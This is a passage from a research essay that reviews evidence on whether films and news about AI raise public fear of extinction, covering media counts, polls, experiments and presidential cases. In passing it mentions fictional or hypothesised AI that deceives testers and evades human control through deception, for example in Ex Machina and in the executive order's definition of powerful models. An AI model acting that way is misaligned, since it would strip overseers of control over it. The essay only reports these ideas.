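A larger change was in how often AI was the source of the danger. Two members of the team independently read 200 of the danger sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before ChatGPT, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific harms such as fraud. Vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these threats were probably about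 extinction, but the team did not count extinction separately.

The amount of coverage changed far more than its content. The sites published an average of 132 of the collected articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 a month afterwards. The number of articles with some mention of danger therefore rose as follows:

132 × 37.7% ≈ 50 a month before

842 × 44.8% ≈ 377 a month after

That is more than seven times as many, mostly because the papers ran more than six times as much news about AI. Readers who felt in 2023 that the papers had suddenly filled with warnings were right, though the typical article had changed much less. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

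### How often the news mentions extinction

Two studies from 2025 come closer to measuring the worry itself. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported some harm from AI. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to summarise the harms and sort them into categories, and an article could appear in more than one category.

| Category of harm | Share of articles |
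|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control and AI that acts against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Since every article in this sample reported a harm, 7.2% overstates how often the news as a whole mentions existential risk. The researchers started with 42,853 articles about AI, and about 1,181 of them, or 2.8%, ended up in the existential category. The model that sorted the articles put about 15% of a test sample in a plainly wrong category, but even a large error would leave existential risk with far fewer articles than jobs, elections or discrimination.

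The other study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), does not necessarily contradict this, although its figures seem to at first. It analysed 12,385 articles about AI harms published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and placed 20.0% of the American ones in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category covers any system that works badly, including both chatbots with weak safeguards and systems that could end humanity. The share about loss of control was therefore at most 20%, and probably much lower.

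In both studies, coverage varied somewhat with the news outlet's politics. Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. In the United States, Allaham and colleagues noticed that right-leaning outlets' coverage of safety discussed AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning outlets' coverage discussed ChatGPT's "crude guardrails". Still, the right-leaning American outlets wrote most about misuse, by which they often meant using AI to promote left-wing views.

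These figures don't support the idea that journalists had turned AI into a film plot. Yet Nick Diakopoulos, one of the three researchers, spoke in 2023 of the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI", according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The same article cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, many of which were sensational and focused on warnings. The figures and these accounts could both be accurate. Headlines are more dramatic than the articles under them, and an average over nearly three years would hide a few months of alarm in the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out.

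None of these teams counted how often articles mention fictional machines, but there is some evidence about what else journalists compare AI to. Two researchers read coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thinks journalists served the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, a complaint almost opposite to the usual one about scary stories.

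The counts are also getting old. Even the most recent large study, by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, uses articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. They identify whether to slow down or speed up AI as one of three main debates about it, but their data ends well before Jacob Coxon resigned. His announcement drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Extinction may well take up much more than 3% of AI coverage now, but nobody seems to have published a newer count.

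### Terminators as illustrations

Readers see an article's picture before they read the text, and the people whose argument it reports rarely choose that picture. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first warned about AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She points out that real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent. The institute's 2015 letter did not mention extinction, so a picture of a red-eyed robot above a report on it would have misled readers about what the signers had said.

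Javorsky was speaking from memory, and "every" is probably an exaggeration, but others have noticed the same habit. AI4Media, a European research network, says a search for pictures of artificial intelligence brings up shiny humanoid robots, glowing blue brains and the Terminator. One editor quoted in Better Images of AI's *Avoiding toy robots* said that Terminators "still come up as a visual shorthand", and that people in a hurry take what the picture libraries offer. Software is also hard to photograph. The interviewer in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* admits having used eerie robots and blue code too.

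*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025), the one large count of such pictures, examined 818 images from AI articles published in six German newspapers and magazines in 2019, 2022 and 2023. People were the dominant subject, well ahead of robots. *Robots and Code*, a smaller study of the German press, looked only at 2024 articles about the dangers of AI and did find the robots and androids of science fiction. The two results are compatible, because articles about AI's dangers may use robot pictures more often than other AI articles do. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the work of people who warn about existential risk is the most likely to appear next to a science fiction robot.

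Several groups have tried to provide alternatives. Dihal and Duarte (2023) wrote *Better Images of AI*, a guide for people who make or choose pictures, after a year of discussions with more than 100 experts. AI4Media commissioned artists and held an open call, which produced 14 free images about human labour, power and the use of natural resources. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes a 38-page guide to making new pictures from archive material. These resources would improve most articles about AI, but they would not help an editor much with an article about loss of control, for which a picture of a mine or a data worker would be misleading in a different way.

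The Future of Life Institute has tried to change the stories people tell about AI. It has run a competition for teams who imagine good futures with AI, and helped set up a contest for television scripts. One winning script is about a town where AI serves everyone equally until a rare murder unsettles the residents. Javorsky wants people to have something to aim for, which is reasonable, but a story about a pleasant future explains the institute's own argument no better than the Terminator does, while a story like *WarGames* would explain it better.

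### What a count of stories leaves out

All of this work describes what films and news reports contain. It doesn't measure what audiences take from them, which can vary widely even for the same film. *Terminator 2* has a killer robot, but also an older model that protects a boy and learns to value human life. Curtin thinks most viewers remember the apocalypse, but gives no figures. Someone interested in AI safety may see *Ex Machina* as a warning about a system that deceives its testers. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a review of research, mentions scholars who see Ava, the film's AI, as a feminist robot seeking independence from the man who made her. A researcher who codes the film has to choose one reading, which may not be the one viewers took from it.

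Counts also give every item the same weight, so an article that 50 people read adds as much to the 7.2% as one that 5 million read. Both 2025 studies left out most paywalled articles. People who are already worried may seek out frightening articles that others never open. To find out whether stories make anyone more afraid, researchers have to ask the audience, or show a story to some people and not to others.

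## Surveys and experiments on audiences

Research on whether stories change people's picture of the world began with television violence. George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed cultivation theory from the late 1960s, which holds that long exposure to a medium gradually shapes what a person thinks reality is like. A single crime drama changes very little, but someone who watches television for hours every day sees violence repeatedly and may come to think real life is about as violent. Gerbner and his colleagues found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chances of encountering violence than light viewers did.

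Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who have watched hostile machines on screen for years will be more likely than others to expect them in real life. Gerbner focused on total viewing because he thought most programmes taught much the same lessons. Later researchers often study a single genre, such as science fiction.

In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald cast doubt on the early findings on violence by surveying people in high-crime and low-crime areas of Toronto. People who watched more television were more afraid of crime, but they also tended to live in the more dangerous areas. After accounting for local crime, the researchers found no overall relationship between viewing and fear. In surveys about science fiction and AI, a link between fiction and worry could likewise reflect some other difference between people.

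### A national survey from 2020

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, studied both total viewing and science fiction viewing. For the study, the research organisation NORC interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. They also said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The team averaged these three answers on a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

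The first interview also asked what came to mind when people thought of artificial intelligence. An answer could fall into more than one category.

| First thing that came to mind | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology in general, such as robots or computers | 935 | 48% |
| Danger, such as surveillance or job losses | 260 | 13% |
| Science fiction | 203 | 11% |
| Specific uses, such as Alexa or self-driving cars | 174 | 9% |
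| Benefits to society | 172 | 9% |

Only 56 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by machines. *Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times, more than any other fictional example. About 1% of the sample mentioned both danger and science fiction. That figure probably understates the overlap, because many answers were a word or two long, and someone who wrote only "Terminator" may well have meant that AI is dangerous.

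People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to mention danger. Their viewing was also not significantly related to their support for AI in March or to how that support changed by the autumn. The estimated difference in that change between the least frequent viewers and those who watched nearly every day was 0.06 points (0.02 for each of the three steps on the viewing scale), with a margin of error of about 0.18. Total television viewing made no significant difference either. These averages support neither version of cultivation theory.

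People who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI than those who seldom did. This fits the news coverage from those months. In a sample of 114 American news stories, 55% presented AI as a means of progress and 33% as a danger.

Science fiction mattered somewhat more in combination with other habits. In the team's full model, the effect of one extra step of viewing depends on how often a person follows technology news and how often they talk about technology:

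0.02 + (0.06 × 3) = 0.20 (follows the news nearly every day, seldom talks about technology)

0.02 − (0.09 × 3) = −0.25 (talks about technology nearly every day, seldom follows the news)

0.02 + (0.06 × 3) − (0.09 × 3) = −0.07 (does both nearly every day)

Over three steps, these come to 0.60, −0.75 and −0.21 points. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the friendly machines in films seem plausible and the hostile ones exaggerated. Frightening films may also give people more to talk about than reassuring ones, which would explain why fans who talked a lot became less supportive. But these combinations raised the share of variation in support that the model explained by less than one percentage point, and the team warn against overstating them.

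The survey measured support for AI, not fear of extinction. Someone might want to ban AI because of job losses, or support it while thinking it could end humanity. The survey is good evidence that science fiction fans were not generally hostile to AI in 2020, but only indirect evidence of how much they worried about existential risk.

### Three explanations for one correlation

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) held focus groups and ran an online survey of Americans, which received 1,222 responses. They found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were significantly related to their beliefs about real AI. Those who thought films and programmes depicted AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a tool for surveillance.

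This does not contradict the NORC survey, because finding a film realistic is different from having watched it. The influence could also run the other way, since a person who already expects machines to turn on people will probably find *The Terminator* more realistic than someone who does not.

Surveys that measure viewing have a similar problem. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 40% of those who often watch science fiction are afraid of AI, compared with 25% of everyone else. The films may have frightened them. Frightened people may also choose to watch films about the thing they fear. Or a strong interest in AI may lead people both to watch the films and to worry, as in this invented example:

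| | Often watch science fiction | Of whom afraid | Seldom watch it | Of whom afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow AI closely (400) | 300 | 150 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Do not follow AI (600) | 150 | 30 (20%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All (1,000) | 450 | 180 (40%) | 550 | 140 (25%) |

Science fiction films have no effect on fear of AI here. Whether or not they watch science fiction, half of the people who follow AI closely are afraid, compared with a fifth of everyone else. The bottom row shows a gap between viewers and non-viewers only because people who follow AI closely watch more science fiction.

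Interest in AI may partly explain any link between watching science fiction and worrying about AI. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* describes a YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults from late 2024, in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. If people who say they know a great deal about AI also watch more science fiction, a survey that doesn't account for their interest in AI will overstate the films' effect.

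Interviewing the same people twice helps to establish whether their viewing or their opinions came first. Because Brewer and colleagues knew what each person thought in March, they could check whether science fiction viewers changed their minds afterwards. But this method can detect only changes in the six months between interviews. Someone whom *The Terminator* frightened at the age of 12 would have been equally frightened in both interviews, so the analysis would have missed the film's effect.

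### Asking people what influenced them

In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people directly how much science fiction had influenced their views of AI. Of these, 113 (93%) reported some influence, and 16 said it had influenced them extremely. The team found respondents through internet forums, some of them for science fiction fans, and then through their own contacts, and 41 respondents had doctorates. Because the sample was unrepresentative and people are poor judges of what has shaped their opinions, 93% is not a useful estimate for the public.

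Vicsek and Pinter (2026) used a better method in *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. Half of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

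Students described bad futures vividly and often drew on films. Many thought of *Terminator* first, and one answered only "Like the Matrix!" They described good futures briefly and vaguely, with examples such as better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think it matters politically because people are unlikely to work towards a future they cannot picture.

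Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven had brought it up themselves. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Such students had picked up the plots from jokes, the internet and conversation. This is a serious problem for any survey that compares viewers with non-viewers. If everyone has picked up the Skynet story, fiction could have made everyone more afraid without producing any correlation between viewing and fear.

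Although the students could imagine the worst scenarios, they tended to place them 100 to 200 years away and gave them a low probability even then. Most thought that films exaggerated real problems. Only two considered films highly realistic, while six thought them completely unrealistic. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience of programs such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation and jobs.

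A few students reacted against the films and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They add that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. Field suspected that some experts did this. In both cases fiction would make people less worried, the opposite of what the fiction claim predicts.

The study covers a small number of students in one city and can't show that science fiction caused the gap. People may find disasters easier to describe than happiness, whatever the subject. The researchers could test this by asking students to imagine very good and very bad futures for a technology that appears in few films, such as batteries. If the bad futures were again more vivid by a similar margin, films about AI would be a poor explanation for the gap.

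### How many people fear extinction

The best-known recent figure comes from an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, which had a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* describes a poll that asked similar questions, as did one that the research company Public First conducted for POLITICO in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

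| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | YouGov, 1,110 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight, 1,509 | Concern about "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned, 41% very or extremely |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
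| September 2026 | Public First, 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% significant or almost certain |

The last two rows come from different questions, so the rise from 53% to 63% is not evidence that opinion changed. Someone can see a "moderate risk" of extinction without thinking extinction is "somewhat likely". The level of concern reported also depends on the cut-off. The Verasight figure falls from 69% to 41% if we leave out people who were only somewhat concerned.

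The answers in the October 2025 poll are also hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that people could no longer control it. At least 24% must therefore have called both outcomes likely. Some may have used "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate for extinction by 2100 was only 2%. Opinion has probably shifted since then, but the wording must account for much of the gap between 2% and 53%.

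Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to change. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was higher later in 2025 than in March of that year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. These increases are hard to attribute to the famous films, which most viewers had known for decades. Newer films may have had some effect, such as *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (May 2025), in which an AI tries to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. But people also used AI more and read more news about it over the same period, and polls alone can't separate these influences.

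One YouGov poll is relevant to the outsider claim. It asked Americans whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and 41% were, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. Working in the industry does not seem to reassure people, although most of these workers had probably never built an AI system, and some may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

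Much of this fear does not lead to action. According to SmarterArticles, about 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom run public campaigns about AI, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They conclude from a review of opinion research and their own tests of campaign messages that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners would presumably find extinction an easier subject if films had made the public dread a machine uprising.

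### The "killer robots" experiment

An experiment avoids the problem of the third factor by assigning treatments at random, so people who follow AI closely will be about equally common in each group. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one of the first such experiments on science fiction in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018.

Their subject was autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Campaigners who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and newspapers have illustrated the debate with pictures from *Terminator*. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. Writing in Good Authority, a site about political science, Young and Carpenter explain how they tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans:

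1. Each person went through a list of hit films and television series, several of which feature killer robots, and marked the ones they had seen.
2. Half of the sample did this before answering questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. Psychologists call this kind of reminder priming. The other half saw the list afterwards.
3. The wording also varied, so that the researchers could see whether people became more hostile when a question called the weapons "killer robots".
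4. Young and Carpenter then compared how strongly the groups opposed the weapons, and whether the films people had seen made a difference.

Neither the name "killer robots" nor the reminder had a significant effect. People who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had seen the list first. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted fans.

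Nobody assigned people to watch science fiction, so the difference between fans and other people is only a correlation, and fans may also differ in their politics or their interest in technology. The order of the questions was random, so if fans who were reminded of the films were more hostile than fans who were not, the reminder probably caused the extra hostility. But this is the effect of remembering a film just before answering a question, which may last only a few minutes, and not the effect of having seen the film. The most devoted fans are also a small part of a sample of 1,000, so the estimate for them is less certain than the result for everyone.

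Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons for not wanting machines to decide whom to kill. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that the "killer robots" label did not increase opposition, and concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear the public already had.

Opinions about these weapons can still change, even though a frightening name did not change people's answers. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found that support rose when a survey presented the weapons as more militarily necessary. He discusses the result in a reply to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva (2016).

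Pictures from films may strengthen the message they accompany. In a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and three colleagues, which Brewer and colleagues summarise, participants saw AI described as either a means of progress or a danger. They also saw pictures of friendly robots or of menacing machines such as Skynet. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the warning with a menacing picture and highest among those who saw the positive description with a friendly one. A picture of a *Terminator* robot above a news article that warns about AI could therefore make readers more hostile to AI.

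Obozintsev, however, tested positive and negative descriptions of AI in a University of Delaware thesis and found almost no effect on people's opinions. Participants still described killer robots from films when they answered in their own words. Like the students in Budapest, they drew on films to talk about AI, but there is little sign that the films determined whether they supported it.

### Headlines about extinction

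Most other experiments on AI use warnings from the news instead of stories. The largest are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the common complaint that people who warn of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing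 various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
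|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, we would expect three or four of the tests to look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

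People who read about existential risk rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing it on a five-point scale. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 and was not significant after correction. The best evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such fall in Study 3, which was larger. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction even rated AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

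Immediate harms also worried people more than extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, but they rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious if they happened. The University College London survey found much the same among researchers.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025), a reply on LessWrong, welcomes the finding but objects to Hoes's description, on social media, of existential risk as "sci-fi doom". It adds that any bias she had was against people who worry about extinction. This makes the result somewhat more convincing, since she had no obvious wish to defend them.

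The experiments don't test another form of the complaint, that existential risk draws money, expertise and political attention away from other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to treat AI as human, makes this version of the complaint. A minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget may have to choose between existential risk and other problems, even though a reader can easily worry about both.

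These experiments are relevant to the claim about fiction mainly because they show that a few headlines can raise people's estimates of what AI might do. The increase was small, and Hoes and Gilardi measured it during the session in which people read the headlines. The experiments do not show that the increase lasts, or that a film would have the same effect.

### Where the evidence disagrees

People report more influence from fiction than researchers have measured. Of the 60 students in Budapest, 52 said science fiction had influenced them, but Brewer and colleagues found no overall relationship between watching science fiction and supporting AI. The students said they used films to picture a disaster without expecting it to happen, which would explain both results.

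Young and Carpenter's correlation and experiment also gave different results. Devoted fans were more hostile to autonomous weapons, but reminding people of the films had no overall effect. The fans may have differed from other people to begin with, as in the example of those who follow AI closely. The experiment may also have missed a real effect, because it added only a brief reminder to many years of exposure. Someone who has known about Skynet since childhood learns nothing new from seeing *Terminator* on a list. Cultivation theory is about those years of exposure, so a ten-minute experiment can't refute it.

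Headlines changed people's ratings, but a list of films did not. This may be because headlines are presented as fact and can tell readers something they have not heard before, such as that a well-known scientist thinks AI could cause extinction.

There is little direct evidence about stories written to warn readers of AI. Field's small test on experts, which included one dramatic account of the near future, found no significant effect. The "Doomsday" reading packet in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is nonfiction, consisting of a technical overview of catastrophic risks and a news report about Geoffrey Hinton. No published experiment seems to have tracked people's estimates of existential risk for several months after showing them a whole film or a long scenario about AI.

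Such an experiment would not be very difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, *WarGames* or a film without AI. Before the film, straight afterwards and three months later, they would ask each person how likely an existential catastrophe is. They would also ask what the person thought would go wrong. *The Terminator* might make viewers more afraid of machines that hate people, and *WarGames* might make them more afraid of badly specified goals.

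It would need many more participants than Field had. A standard rule for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If ratings on a five-point scale varied as much as those in Field's survey, and a film had the same effect as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, the calculation would be:

16 × (1.19 ÷ 0.25)² ≈ 363 people in each group

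With three films, the researchers would need nearly 1,100 people to complete the study, and they would have to recruit more because some would drop out before the final interview. Many would already have seen *The Terminator*, so the result would be most informative about those who had not.

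## Recorded cases in government and industry

Researchers can't run randomised experiments on how stories affect powerful people, so the evidence comes from single cases in which someone reports that a film or book came before a decision. The strength of each case depends on who reported it, how long afterwards, and what else favoured the same decision.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened on 3 June 1983. Ronald Reagan watched it the next evening at Camp David. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls arranging the screening through Nancy Reagan's office.

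The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *Dark Territory*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 8 June Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile. He put down his notes, described the film's plot at length, and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. Memos, working groups and studies followed. On 17 September 1984, 15 months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

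Some of this is easy to confirm. A 1983 White House memo lists the members of Congress who met Reagan that morning, and Lou Cannon's 1991 biography describes him retelling the plot. The exchange with Vessey appeared in Kaplan's book in 2016, 33 years after the event.

Kaplan (2016) claims in a newspaper article, *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, that the film "directly influenced" American policy on cyberattacks. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* makes the same claim. But Kaplan's book also describes several earlier pressures on that policy. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. By about 1980, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had realised that Soviet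 spies could do to American systems whatever the agency was doing to theirs. The agency had set up a Computer Security Center before Reagan took office.

Vessey got his answer from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the NSA. Latham then drafted a directive that put the NSA in charge of securing the country's computers and made the holder of his own post chairman of the new committee. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) gives foreign spying as its main reason and replaces an earlier directive on protecting communications. It doesn't mention the film, though an official directive would be unlikely to.

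Latham had reasons to want such a policy regardless of the film. But the film came out 16 years after Ware's warning, and according to Kaplan, no president had discussed such attacks before Reagan asked Vessey his question. The film probably got Reagan interested in a problem that specialists already understood, and it may have sped up the directive.

Ware had also advised the screenwriters. When they doubted that a military computer could be reached by telephone, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The film therefore carried an expert's warning to the president. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in cinema, calls this "The WarGames Effect" and told MEL Magazine that scientists have advised on films about asteroids and epidemics for the same purpose.

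Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it strengthened the president's existing fear of accidental nuclear war. But he told MEL Magazine that films did not change Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. His account doesn't contradict Kaplan's claim, which is about computer security.

Some people worried about the computer itself. Weinberg recalls that when the film ended, Nancy Reagan asked whether a computer malfunction could really bring the world so close to nuclear disaster. According to Lasker, the general commanding the base the screenwriters visited liked their message that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons. But the directive dealt with people who break into computers, as the teenager does. The lawyer Kevin Bankston says Congress also concentrated on hackers, and that members watched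 clips of the film in hearings on the first federal laws against hacking. The most famous case of a film influencing technology policy is therefore weak evidence that films lead governments to act on fears of AI.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required the leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, and told officials to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported the same day, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

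Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden and led the work on the order. He said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. Reed had not said that, and his joke implied Biden was already worried.

The dates also count against the film. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July a fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced that the administration was "currently developing an executive order". Boak and O'Brien do not say which weekend Biden saw the film, so he may have seen it before the fact sheet came out. But officials were working on the order within nine days of the film's release, and by then many people had been urging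 Biden and his staff to act:

- In March, his science adviser Arati Prabhakar demonstrated AI to him on a laptop in the Oval Office. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, attributes the order to the shock of ChatGPT.
- In the spring, Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology briefed Reed. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, reports that the meeting hardened his belief that AI would make it difficult to tell what is real.
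- In May, Biden and his vice-president met the heads of four AI companies.
- In June, Biden met researchers in San Francisco and discussed AI by telephone with Barack Obama, who later gave advice on the order, according to The Blaze, which cites NBC News.

The order's content suggests which of these mattered. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. They report that he gave priority to labelling because such fakes were possible. The Entity also imitates a character's voice, so the film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but he had other reasons to know about it. The order comes closest to the film's plot in its definition of the most powerful models, which includes those that could evade human control through deception. The definition lists this danger after weapons of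 mass destruction and cyberattacks.

The report about Biden is better evidence that he saw the film than that it influenced him. Someone who was in the room described the viewing within months, but didn't mention any question or instruction that followed. The report about Reagan came much later, but it does mention a question or instruction.

### *Terminator* at the Pentagon

Military officials refer to films openly. Ian Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls such references "rhetorical repertoires", meaning stock images that officials use to explain the stakes.

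Two senior US defence officials referred to the same film, The Terminator, in different ways. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a reason for caution when he described a "Terminator conundrum" about how people will know what is in the mind of an intelligent machine that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Work's question could easily become a reason to build the same weapons.

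Fiction can also make an official's job harder. General John Shanahan told Congress that people would think of AI as science fiction until they had tried it for themselves, and that they had to believe it was real. Reynolds also mentions Reagan's missile defence programme, which came to be known as "Star Wars". David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of its advisory panels, resigned in 1985 because he did not think the programme's software, including the AI, could be trusted. His doubts came from his knowledge of the technology rather than from fiction.

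Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators encourages an arms race and distracts from the duller ways in which armies already use AI, such as sorting data and helping to choose targets. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among ordinary readers of headlines about extinction, but nobody has repeated their experiment with generals. Reynolds's essay shows how officials talk but does not claim that the films decided policy. The Pentagon had already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force in 2012, four years before Selva's remark.

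### How *AI 2027* turned forecasts into a story

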